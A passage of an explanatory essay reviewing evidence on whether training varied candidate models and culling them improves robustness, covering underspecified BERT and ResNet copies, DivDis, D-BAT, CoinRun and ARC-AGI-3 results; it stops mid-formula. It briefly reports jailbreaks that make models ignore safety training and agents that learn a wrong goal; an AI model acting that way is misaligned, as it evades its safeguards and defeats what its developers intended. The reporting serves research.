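D'Amour and colleagues also tested carry-over directly by checking whether copies that did well on one stress test did well on others. Among the 50 ResNet-50 copies, and among 30 copies of the larger classifier, they found no clear correlation between scores on different kinds of image corruption. With so few copies, they could easily have missed a correlation of 0.2. But noise in the tests can't explain the result for pixelation, because with 50,000 test images, luck would typically shift a copy's score by about 0.2 points, far less than the 2.4-point difference between copies.

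Their data on language are more detailed. They pre-trained BERT five times from scratch, trained each of the five on the sentence task with 20 seeds, and tested the 100 copies on HANS and other stress tests. The table shows rank correlations between tests. A correlation of 1 means two tests rank the copies in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| Stress tests | Correlation |
|---|---|
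| Antonyms, in familiar and unfamiliar genres of text | 0.8 |
| Spelling errors, in familiar and unfamiliar genres | 0.8 |
| Added negation, and added word overlap | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Spelling errors, and numerical reasoning | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Antonyms, and spelling errors | 0.0 to 0.2 |
| HANS, and each of the other tests | −0.1 to 0.2 |

Suppose a developer keeps the top fifth of the copies on one test. If the next test is unrelated, a fifth of the survivors will be in the top fifth on that test too. If the scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.1 between the two tests raises that share to only 24%, a correlation of 0.5 to 44%, and a correlation of 0.8 to about 65%.

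Carry-over was therefore strong between two versions of the same test, moderate between a few related tests, and very weak between most others. The correlations of 0.8 suggest that at least the antonym and spelling tests measure something stable, so the weak correlation between those two is probably not just noise. The negation and word-overlap tests both add a meaningless phrase to the second sentence, which may be why their results are similar. But another test pads the first sentence with meaningless words, and its correlation with either of them was at most 0.1, so tests that look alike can expose different weaknesses.

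These results are discouraging for culling, but they come from copies of one model. All 100 had the same design and training data. They came from only five pre-training runs, and copies from the same run often behaved alike. A more varied set might include a candidate with an advantage on many tests.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests for a different purpose. They advise developers to design the tests around each application's requirements and to choose models that meet them. A hospital about to buy a new camera can choose the copy that does best on photographs from that camera, which doesn't require carry-over. They also warn that averaging the copies' answers, a popular way to raise ordinary accuracy, may do worse on a stress test than one carefully chosen copy.

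### Abilities that some copies never learn

The seed still affects the results of more recent language models, at least small ones. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each size of network. At many sizes the copies fell into two distinct groups, one that did well on the longer numbers and one that did badly. In larger networks, more of the copies were in the successful group.

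Zhao and colleagues also taught networks to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, one that moves the main auxiliary verb to the front and one that moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules differ on sentences like "The dog that has slept can run", where only the first rule produces correct English. Most of the 80 six-layer networks followed the correct rule on nearly every such test sentence, but some followed the wrong one just as consistently. Most three-layer networks scored around 70% because they followed neither rule consistently.

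Culling would work very well on the six-layer networks. The training questions can't distinguish the two groups, but a handful of new sentences would. The networks that passed would also do well on other sentences, since a network that has learned the correct rule applies it widely. But all these sentences test a single rule of grammar, so doing well on them doesn't show that the same networks would be better at anything else.

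Retraining large language models many times is expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5, a family of pre-trained models from Alibaba. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then continued training with 80 seeds. With the half-billion-parameter model and one mixture of training data, some copies relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions, while others scored close to zero because they didn't produce answers in the right format. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model and the same mixture, the copies consistently relearned the format. The split was not visible in the copies' overall training losses, which formed a single smooth cluster. This experiment measures how well damaged models recover, which may differ from how much models trained from scratch would vary.

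In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied fully retrained copies of Pythia, a family of public language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some copies of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten copies did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters.

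The copies learned the task abruptly and at different times, with larger models learning it earlier on average. This sudden improvement came when a model learned which earlier parts of the text to attend to. When the researchers took attention patterns from a copy just after it improved and imposed them on the version saved just before, the earlier version could do most of what the later one could.

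This suggests that a copy without some ability may just be slow to learn it. A developer who culls that copy could lose one that would soon have caught up, and might do better to train for longer or use a larger model. But larger models don't always vary less. In the grammar experiment, it was the larger networks that split into two groups. The Pythia and Qwen models in these studies are far smaller than today's leading systems, so it is unclear how much copies of those systems would differ.

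### Do unusual tests add anything?

If ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy on unusual data, developers can deploy the most accurate model without running outlier tests. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that it often does. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to modern networks, and tested them on data such as foggy images, photographs from different collections and satellite images from later years. They then plotted the two accuracies against each other, after rescaling both with the probit function, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. In nine of the ten comparisons they summarise, a straight line accounted for at least 94% of the variation between models. The exception was wildlife photographs from new cameras, where it accounted for 88% among pre-trained models and 54% among the rest.

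They offer a simple mathematical model of why this happens. Two classes of data form round clouds in a space with many dimensions, and a change in the data moves the clouds' centres and alters their spread. The model then predicts that, approximately,

probit(unusual accuracy) = (α/γ) · probit(ordinary accuracy),

where α is the factor by which the change scales the distance between the two centres and γ is the factor by which it scales the spread. With α/γ at 0.7, the value in their simulation, a classifier with 95% ordinary accuracy gets about 88% on the changed data, and one with 80% gets about 72%.

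The change also pushes the data in a random direction, but in a space with so many dimensions, a random push hardly affects any particular classifier. The result can fail if someone who knows the classifiers' weaknesses chooses the direction. HANS similarly targets shortcuts that models were expected to learn. Outlier tests written to break models are therefore more likely to add information than random changes to the data.

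The straight lines are compatible with the differences between D'Amour and colleagues' copies. A line through models with ordinary accuracies from 30% to 95% can fit very well even if models at 94% differ by a few points on unusual data. When all the candidates have almost the same ordinary accuracy, a developer has to choose between them based on those few points, which the line doesn't predict.

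Sometimes the differences are much larger. Miller and colleagues took models that look for breast cancer in tissue images and tested them on images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with about 95% accuracy on ordinary tests scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Coverage was excellent here, but to find the good models, the developer would have needed images from the new hospital or a test that predicts results on them.

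Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that higher ordinary accuracy can even go with lower accuracy on unfamiliar data. They took ten networks trained on the same tissue images with different seeds, and retrained the last layer of each with ten more seeds for between one and ten passes through the data. Within nearly all of the ten networks, the versions with slightly higher ordinary accuracy tended to do worse on images from the new hospital. The pattern was clearer among other classifiers they deliberately trained to differ. They also found trade-offs, to different extents, in four of five other datasets.

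Such trade-offs arise when a model relies on a clue that is useful only in the training data. If most photographs of ducks have water behind them, a classifier that looks for water will score higher on an ordinary test but do worse on ducks in a field. Teney and colleagues prove that, in a simple linear model, adding one such clue lowers the error on ordinary data but raises it on sufficiently different data.

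They argue that earlier studies missed these trade-offs because of which models those studies compared. In their own data, the trade-off disappeared when they kept only the versions trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. They admit that it's hard to estimate how common trade-offs are. The best published methods for the tissue images use extra knowledge of the task and beat all of their models on both measures, so the trade-off results from one way of training and isn't inherent to the task.

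Each pattern has a different consequence for culling.

| Ordinary and unusual accuracy among the candidates | Consequence for culling |
|---|---|
| They rise together | The most accurate candidate is a good choice, and outlier tests add little |
| Similar ordinary accuracy, very different unusual accuracy | Only an informative outlier test can find the good candidates |
| They trade off | Keeping only the most accurate candidates discards the best ones |
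| Every candidate does badly on unusual data | Culling can't help, and the developer needs different candidates |

A developer can't know which row applies to a situation nobody has foreseen, so it is risky to start by discarding every candidate that falls slightly short on the ordinary task. SMERL does a milder version of this by withholding its bonus from policies outside the margin.

### Choosing a model for a new domain

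Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ways of choosing a model when the images it will meet differ from those in training. Their test bed, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each divided into domains. One dataset, for example, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The researchers trained networks on all the domains except one and tested them on the one they had left out. They tried nine training methods with 20 random choices of settings each, and trained 45,900 networks in total. They then chose among the 20 in three ways:

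- by accuracy on spare images from the training domains;
- by leaving out one training domain at a time, training on the others, and averaging the accuracy on the missing domains, then retraining on all of them with the best settings;
- by accuracy on images from the new domain itself, which a developer would not normally have.

Choosing models with images from the new domain gave the best results, but for ordinary training the gain over choosing with spare training images averaged only about two percentage points. This is evidence on coverage and adaptation, because it shows that the set often contained a somewhat better model and that data from the new domain could identify it. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that the gap can be large on some datasets, and that models with high accuracy on spare training images often do badly in the new domain.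 It suggests that a major reason is misleading clues shared by the training images and the spare ones.

Leaving out one training domain at a time is the closest of the three methods to culling on outlier tests, because it scores networks on a kind of image they have never seen. It generally did worse than using spare training images, which is weak evidence against carry-over. The evidence is weak because the method selects settings rather than finished networks and trains on fewer domains while doing so. It then retrains with the winning settings, and the resulting network could behave differently from the ones that passed.

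The choice of training method mattered less than many researchers had expected. With a modern network and randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured training images, ordinary training matched or beat methods designed for new domains. On the dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it averaged 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier result. Randomly altering the training images is a simple form of anticipate-and-train, and culling would have to improve on the results it already gives.

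## Evidence from classifiers trained to disagree

Retrained copies of a model often rely on the same shortcut, and then no cull can remove it. Several research groups have therefore trained classifiers to disagree with one another, hoping that at least one will learn something better than the shortcut. A common test is Waterbirds, in which a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. In the standard training set of 4,795 pictures, about 5% show a bird on a mismatched background. A harder version leaves these out, so that every waterbird is over water and every landbird is over land.

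Two rules then fit the training pictures equally well. The bird rule classifies each picture by the bird, and the background rule classifies it by what is behind the bird.

| Picture | Bird rule | Background rule |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | Waterbird | Waterbird |
| Landbird on land | Landbird | Landbird |
| Waterbird on land | Waterbird | Landbird |
| Landbird on water | Landbird | Waterbird |

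The training set contains only the kinds of picture in the top two rows, so making it larger would not help. If two classifiers followed their rules exactly, one labelled picture of a waterbird on land would be enough to tell them apart. Real classifiers make mistakes, so suppose one mostly follows the bird rule and is right on 90% of the pictures where the two disagree. Choosing the classifier that agrees with the label on one such picture then selects the bird classifier 90% of the time, and choosing the one that agrees with most of three labels selects it 97% of the time.

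This works only if at least one of the trained classifiers follows the bird rule. Ordinary training tends to produce whichever rule is simplest for the network, a tendency called simplicity bias, and a background is often simpler to recognise than a bird.

### Many heads on one network

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced a method called DivDis. It uses one network with several output layers, or heads, each of which gives its own answer. Besides the labelled training pictures, it needs unlabelled pictures from the new setting, such as birds on all sorts of backgrounds. It works like this:

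1. Run the labelled pictures through the network and adjust every head to make fewer mistakes.
2. Run the unlabelled pictures through it and adjust the heads so that the answers of one reveal as little as possible about the answers of another.
3. Repeat both steps until the heads all fit the training data but differ on the unlabelled pictures.
4. Find the unlabelled pictures on which the heads differ most, ask a person to label a few, and keep the head that gets the most right.

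The first three steps minimise

loss = Σ L_class(f_i) + λ₁ · Σ L_MI(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ · Σ L_reg(f_i),

where f_i is head i, L_class measures its mistakes on the labelled pictures, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. L_MI is the mutual information between the answers of two heads on the unlabelled pictures:

L_MI = Σ p(a, b) · ln [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ].

Here p(a, b) is how often one head answers a while the other answers b, and the sum covers every pair of answers.

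Suppose the unlabelled pictures are divided equally among the four rows of the table. If both heads follow the background rule, they always agree, and L_MI is ln 2, or 0.69. If one head switches to the bird rule, all four pairs of answers become equally common and L_MI falls to zero. If that head instead reverses the background rule, the heads disagree on every picture, but L_MI is still 0.69 because each head's answer determines the other's. Lee and colleagues chose mutual information for this reason, since a head that reverses the background rule has learned nothing about birds.

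A head could also reduce L_MI to zero by answering "landbird" for every unlabelled picture. To discourage this, L_reg penalises a head whose mix of answers is far from the expected mix, which is usually the mix of labels in the training set.

Lee and colleagues normally used two heads and 16 labels to choose between them. In another test, where each picture combined a handwritten digit with a car or a truck, one label was enough if it was for the picture on which the heads differed most. With randomly chosen pictures, it took about 32 labels. On the harder version of Waterbirds and a similar set of faces, DivDis with four labels outperformed two other methods that trained further on 128 labelled pictures from the new setting.

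The number is small because the heads differ so much. Lee and colleagues prove that

m = 2 · (ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

randomly chosen labels are enough to pick the best of N heads with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the gap between the error rates of the best two. With two heads and a δ of 0.05, a gap of 40 percentage points requires 55 labels, but a gap of 10 points requires 877.

### Results against other methods

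The next table gives results on the harder version of Waterbirds. The last column shows each method's accuracy on its worst of the four kinds of picture. JTT and Group DRO give extra weight to training examples or groups that a model gets wrong.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst kind of picture |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary training | 60.5% | 7.0% |
| JTT | 44.6% | 26.5% |
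| Group DRO | 55.6% | 47.1% |
| DivDis | 87.6% | 82.4% |

JTT and Group DRO had little chance of working here because they give more weight to exceptions in the training data, and there were none. A more informative comparison trained two networks separately, then used labels to choose between them, as DivDis does with its heads. The chosen network scored only 36.0% on its worst kind of picture. Neither network had learned the bird rule, so choosing between them couldn't help. DivDis's improvement therefore came from training the heads to differ.

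On the original Waterbirds, with its 5% of exceptions, which method did better depended on whether the developer could use background labels as well as bird labels to adjust each method's settings. With both, JTT scored 86.7% on the kind of picture it handled worst, and DivDis scored 85.6%. Without the background labels, JTT fell to 62.5% and DivDis only to 81.0%. On the original set of faces, DivDis scored 55.0% with or without the extra labels, while JTT scored 81.1% with them and 40.6% without.

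DivDis had mixed results on shortcuts that nobody had planted. Many X-rays of people with a collapsed lung show the chest drain that doctors use to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect drains instead. DivDis raised the score for patients without a drain from 0.717 to 0.737, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To get even this improvement, Lee and colleagues selected the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which they could do only because earlier researchers had noticed the problem. DivDis did better on tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data, with an accuracy of 90.4%. The best of five rival methods that also used unlabelled images scored 86.7%, and the others scored between 67.7% and 77.9%.

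These results are evidence that training heads to differ can produce one that works in the new setting, and that a few labels from that setting can identify it. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the chosen head also does better after an unrelated change.

### Separate networks and gradients

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained separate networks one after another, with a method they call D-BAT. They train the first in the ordinary way. The second must fit the same labelled pictures, but it pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled ones:

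A = −ln [ p₁ · (1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁) · p₂ ],

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to "waterbird". If both give 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If the second gives 0.1, it drops to 0.20. D-BAT therefore pushes the second network towards the opposite answer, whereas DivDis pushes the heads towards unrelated answers.

Pagliardini and colleagues also tried using unlabelled pictures that differed from the test pictures. This matters for diversify-and-filter because nobody has pictures of an unforeseen situation. In two of their tests, each picture showed a handwritten digit beside a piece of clothing or a vehicle, and in training the digit always predicted the right answer.

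| Test | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled pictures like the test | D-BAT, other unlabelled pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing beside a digit | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Vehicle beside a digit | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

The gain shrank by about two-thirds for the vehicles, where the other unlabelled pictures showed things like frogs and cats beside the digits, and by about a third for the tissue images, where they came from another hospital. On Office-Home, a collection of photographs and drawings of everyday objects, a single D-BAT network did no better than an ordinary one in this kind of test. So disagreement about one kind of unfamiliar picture can help with another, but how much it helps is hard to predict.

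Pagliardini and colleagues warn that the choice of unlabelled pictures can also create a new shortcut. If all the unlabelled bird pictures are black and white, the second network could follow the background rule in colour pictures and reverse it in black-and-white ones. It would then fit the training data and disagree with the first network on the unlabelled pictures without having learned to recognise birds.

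Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, did not use unlabelled pictures. Their method uses each classifier's input gradient, which measures how strongly its answer would respond to a small change in each feature of the picture. If the only two features are the bird's shape and the background, a classifier that follows the bird rule has a gradient of (1, 0), and one that follows the background rule has a gradient of (0, 1). Multiplying the gradients feature by feature and adding the results gives 0 for these two classifiers and 1 for two that both follow the background rule. Training penalises high totals at every training picture.

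Teney and colleagues tested this on collages of four small images, one of them a handwritten digit. In training, each of the four images predicted the label. They first trained 32 classifiers with standard methods and repeated this five times. Every classifier relied on the digit alone, and none did better than chance when only one of the other images predicted the label. In this case, more candidates from ordinary training would add no coverage.

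Their method leaves the choice of classifier to a separate stage, which can use whatever information about the new setting becomes available. In this respect it is closer than DivDis or D-BAT to the recipe that Lehman and colleagues propose. But it often needs many classifiers. In a comparison by Lee and colleagues, a set of 16 reached 58.4% on the hardest of the four images, while DivDis reached 53.4% with four heads. Guessing would score 50%, and a network trained on that image alone scored 68.7%. When the resolution was doubled, the gradient method did better than chance only on the digits. Lee and colleagues suspect that it works poorly when the input has many dimensions, and they consider the two approaches complementary.

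### What the gains depend on

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) examined why DivDis and D-BAT work when they do. They assumed that someone would always choose the best classifier from each set, so most of their results measure coverage.

Benoit and colleagues found that both methods depend heavily on the mix of unlabelled pictures, which they measure by the share on which the shortcut gives the right answer. In the bird example, this share is 0 if every unlabelled picture shows a bird on the unusual background, and 0.5 if all four kinds of picture are equally common. D-BAT works best at 0, where the bird rule and the background rule give opposite answers on every picture. At 0.5 the rules agree on half the pictures, and D-BAT penalises the second network for getting those right. They prove that in a simple case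 the second network then learns the exact reverse of the shortcut, even though this makes it wrong on the training data. DivDis works best at 0.5, where the two rules' answers are unrelated.

On the pictures of digits and vehicles, accuracy dropped by up to 30 percentage points as the mix of unlabelled pictures moved away from the best one for each method. Changing the weight on disagreement or the number of classifiers did not make up for the drop. The effect was much milder on photographs of faces, where gender was a shortcut for predicting hair colour. As the share of unlabelled pictures on which the shortcut worked rose from 0 to 0.5, the accuracy of D-BAT fell from 84.6% to 82.8%, and that of a version of DivDis rose from 84.8% to 86.1%. But both fell to about 74% when the shortcut worked on every unlabelled picture.

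Benoit and colleagues also prove that diversity alone guarantees very little. Suppose that four new pictures all show waterbirds, and write W for "waterbird" and L for "landbird". Seven classifiers could answer

LLLL, WWLL, LLWW, WLWL, LWLW, WLLW and LWWL.

Any two of these classifiers agree on at most half of the pictures, but none gets more than half right. The general proof gives 2n − 1 such classifiers for n pictures. A flexible enough network could fit the training data and still label the pictures as any of these classifiers does, so something other than diversity has to favour the correct labels.

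In practice that comes from the network's design and earlier training, which make some rules easier to learn than others. Benoit and colleagues tried ten combinations of design and earlier training, three of which are in the table. Like ResNet-50, the vision transformer is a standard design for image classifiers. The Waterbirds figures are for the harder version of the test and the kind of picture on which the classifier did worst.

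| Network | Office-Home: ordinary | Office-Home: D-BAT | Office-Home: DivDis | Waterbirds: ordinary | Waterbirds: D-BAT | Waterbirds: DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no earlier training | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| Vision transformer, trained on ImageNet | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |

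(DivDis does worse on Waterbirds here than in the experiments by Lee and colleagues, partly because Benoit and colleagues used a different build of the dataset and turned off random alterations of the training pictures.)

On Office-Home, replacing the ResNet with the transformer raised ordinary accuracy by about 18 points, much more than training for disagreement, which added at most 3 and sometimes reduced it. On Waterbirds, where the training data contain a perfect shortcut, training for disagreement added about 40 points with the pretrained ResNet, but the transformer did worse with DivDis than with ordinary training. Accuracy on ImageNet did not predict which network would work best.

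More classifiers did not close the gap between networks. For the second-best network on Waterbirds, the best D-BAT classifier scored 57.1% whether the set had two classifiers or five, and DivDis stayed at around 50%. With up to 64 heads, DivDis got worse. Benoit and colleagues suspect that its loss becomes hard to minimise when it averages over so many pairs, which better engineering might fix. More heads can help when there are more clues to find. On the four-image collages, Lee and colleagues raised the accuracy on one image from 66.5% to 75.1% by using four heads instead of two. But a developer facing an unforeseen problem doesn't know how many misleading clues there are.

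In their last experiment, Benoit and colleagues kept the training data fixed and changed the unlabelled pictures. They had built the data so that a ResNet and a simpler network would each rely on a different shortcut. The simpler network reached 89.2% and the ResNet 56.7% with one set of unlabelled pictures, but 55.4% and 77.0% with the other. This is an artificial worst case, and a similar comparison between a ResNet and a transformer had less extreme results. Still, it means that a developer can't choose the best network without considering the unlabelled data.

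### Situations nobody can sample

According to Lee and colleagues, the unlabelled pictures show which differences between classifiers matter most. Developers have no such pictures for an unforeseen situation, and classifiers can label even 100 new pictures, with two possible answers each, in 2^100 different ways. A handful of candidates will include a good one only if the network happens to be biased towards the right rule, or if the developer has unlabelled data that distinguish that rule from the shortcut.

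Such data do not have to include the future event itself. Pictures of waterbirds on beaches and lawns could separate the bird rule from the background rule, and a classifier that follows the bird rule should also recognise a duck on a tennis court, which nobody had thought of. The D-BAT results with tissue from another hospital suggest that this sometimes works. But the developer still needs data in which the misleading clue sometimes points to the wrong answer, and can't check that the data include such cases without some idea of what the clue is.

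*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) tries to do without separate unlabelled data. The method encourages classifiers to disagree on training pictures that are hard to classify. It also avoids comparing every pair of classifiers, which would take 1,225 comparisons for a set of 50. These changes let the researchers apply the idea to ImageNet, and they report better accuracy on unfamiliar images. This removes a large practical obstacle, but hard training pictures may not reveal the relevant differences. If every waterbird in the training set is over water, classifying by the bird and classifying by the background give the same answer on even the hardest waterbird picture.

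None of these studies measures carry-over. Researchers could measure it by discarding the classifiers that fail on waterbirds on land, then comparing the survivors with the whole set on blurred photographs or pencil drawings. A classifier that relies on the bird rather than the background would very likely also work on other backgrounds, but it can still depend on fine detail that blurring removes.

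### When disagreement does harm

Forcing classifiers to disagree can reduce accuracy when a developer deploys several and has to combine their answers. If two classifiers are each right 95% of the time, they can disagree on at most 10% of cases, because at least one is wrong whenever they differ. Making them disagree on 20% would lower their average accuracy to 90% or less.

*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) reports a study of nearly 600 ensembles, which are sets of networks that combine their answers. Encouraging the members to differ could improve ensembles of small networks, but it harmed ensembles of the large networks that people more often use. Discouraging differences often didn't harm the large-network ensembles. A large network already gets most ordinary cases right, so making the members differ is more likely to spoil a right answer than to correct a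 mistake.

DivDis and D-BAT reduce this problem by requiring disagreement only on the unlabelled pictures. The loss of accuracy on ordinary data can then be small. When Pagliardini and colleagues trained sets of four networks to recognise five kinds of object, the D-BAT set averaged 91.2% and an ordinary set 92%. But when one classifier has learned the right rule and another follows a shortcut, averaging their predictions makes the result depend partly on the shortcut. On the unfamiliar tissue images, averaging two D-BAT networks gave 91.9% accuracy, compared with 93.1% for the better of the two. With unlabelled images from the other hospital, the figures were 85.9% and 88.8%.

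Disagreement can still be useful as a warning. Pagliardini and colleagues showed their sets of four networks pictures of objects of kinds they hadn't been trained to recognise. The ordinary set often gave one kind a probability above 0.9, while the D-BAT set mostly stayed below 0.7. A system could respond to this lower confidence by slowing down or asking for help. This can help even when coverage fails, because none of the networks has to be right. But the D-BAT networks were trained to disagree on pictures of five other kinds of object, and they might not disagree on very different inputs.

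Combining different classifiers can also work well when the change is milder. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) deals with changes in how common each subgroup is, such as a move to a place where more waterbirds live on land. Its method, partly inspired by D-BAT, replaces a network's output layer with several classifiers that each compare a picture with typical examples of every class. Training pushes these classifiers to use different features, without needing subgroup labels. The researchers report that, in tests on nine datasets, the method often beat the best earlier methods on the worst-performing subgroup. The training data already include the subgroups, so this is closer to a change in known odds than to an unforeseen event.

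### Agents that learn the wrong goal

An agent can learn a wrong goal much as a classifier learns a wrong rule. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, ordinary agents tend to run to the right and pick up the coin only if it is in their way. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

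The British company Aligned AI claims to have solved the CoinRun problem with an algorithm called ACE. Its agent explores levels in which the coin has moved, without receiving reward information there. ACE uses these levels to separate the two goals that fit the training data, much as DivDis uses unlabelled pictures to separate the bird rule from the background rule. An agent that has both candidate goals can satisfy both by fetching the coin and then running to the right, or a person can tell it which goal is correct. According to Fortune (2023), Rebecca Gorman, the company's chief executive, considers ACE much better at avoiding false associations.

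This is the company's own claim about a proprietary algorithm, so outside researchers can't easily check it. If the claim is right, it is evidence about coverage, because the set of possible goals included the intended one. The game also makes the problem easier than usual. It has two obvious goals, and an agent can pursue both with little extra effort, which would be impossible if they conflicted. The agent also explores the changed levels in advance, which a developer can't arrange for a change nobody has foreseen.

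## Evidence from language models and self-driving systems

Large language models are the biggest success of anticipate-and-train. Their developers train one network on much of the internet and large collections of human feedback, then release it to people who make requests that no developer listed in advance. Lehman and colleagues accept that this works impressively well, even though the training assumes a world that doesn't change. But in January 2025 they argued that scaling alone did not seem to produce robustness to unknown unknowns, because models still invented references, made odd errors of generalisation and could be jailbroken by prompts that got them to ignore their safety training. They also thought it exceedingly ambitious to move a driving policy from the United States to Britain without further training. They acknowledged that the failures of current models keep changing, and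 models have improved a great deal since then.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Players get no instructions and have to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People with no preparation solved all 135 games, but every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

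The scores measure efficiency as well as success. At launch, the score for a level was

(human actions / AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. If the human reference player needs 10 actions, a model that needs 20 gets 25% for the level and one that needs 100 gets 1%. A low score can therefore mean that a model solved the games slowly, and a score of 60% doesn't mean that it solved 60% of them.

| Model | Date (2026) | Setup | Score |
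|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | Official | Below 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Official | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | OpenAI's own settings | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Official | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a game. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. OpenAI had used settings similar to the Provider Adapter's for GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that GPT-5.6 Sol had lost its reasoning after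 every action in the official setup. Some of its apparent inability to cope with new situations was therefore due to this loss.

Astra wrote short notes on each game's objects, rules and controls, then used them to plan. With the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that one broadly trained model can adapt to an unfamiliar game. Astra adapted by working out the rules, much as some broadly trained robot policies adjust to a new body. It did not choose from a set of candidate solutions, so the result supports an alternative to diversify-and-filter.

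It is harder to say how unfamiliar the games were. Their format had been public since March, so developers could have trained models on similar ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Claude Opus 5, but notes that this doesn't show Anthropic trained the model on the exact tasks. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on games of the same genre, although his tests can't identify what data Anthropic used. Astra came out even later, so the same question applies to it.

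Specialised preparation can carry over badly to new tasks. In an earlier test, Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness that people had built by hand for one game. It scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

### Driving in another country

Companies have moved driving systems between countries, but usually with local preparation. In 2025 the British company Wayve reported that its system, trained on British roads, drove about as well in the United States after roughly 500 hours of extra American driving data. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, began its work in Tokyo by having local drivers drive its cars to gather data. It said its London cars would first run with trained specialists in the driver's seat.

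If Wayve's figure is right, most of what the system learned in Britain was still useful in America, since 500 hours is a small amount of data for a driving system. But the figure is the company's own, and the extra data make this an example of anticipate-and-train, whereas Lehman and colleagues asked about a policy that gets no further training. To answer their question, someone independent would have to measure how well a system drives in a new country before any training there.

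Driving in Britain would be a good outlier test for a policy trained only in America, because driving on the left would be new to it. Even a perfect result would not show whether the policy could handle an event that nobody had foreseen, because every developer knows that the British drive on the left.

### What the progress refutes

The ARC-AGI-3 results refute a strong version of the fragility claim, that a broadly trained model cannot cope with an environment whose rules it has to discover. They are much weaker evidence about how such a model would cope with an open world. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and goals and a narrow format, and it does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence. Players can also explore freely because a wrong move only reduces their efficiency, whereas a skid on an icy bridge can cause a crash.

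The claim about fragility could become impossible to refute. Whoever writes a test has foreseen it, so a critic could dismiss every success as involving something known. Critics could avoid this by agreeing in advance on what would count as evidence against the claim. For example, they could freeze a model today and test it on games that other people invent next year, or on the strangest real events of that year. If the model handled nearly all of them, broad training would be enough for most purposes, whatever one thinks of Knight's distinction.

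Similarly, Lehman and colleagues suggest that the failures left after scaling may show what robustness to the unforeseen contributes to intelligence. Those failures have become fewer since they wrote, so diversify-and-filter has less to improve. But neither the game scores nor the driving reports compare a broadly trained model with models that survived a cull, so they can't show which would do better in the cases that still cause failures.

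### How reinforcement learning narrows the range of solutions

Culling requires varied candidates, but the way developers train language models tends to remove variety. Many models go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the correct attempts more likely. Every correct answer earns the same reward, regardless of how often the model has given it before.

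Suppose a model solves the forest problem by the river path in 30% of its attempts and by the hill path in 10%, and fails in the other 60%. In the simplest form of the algorithm, training raises or lowers the model's preference for option i in proportion to

p_i · (r_i − R),

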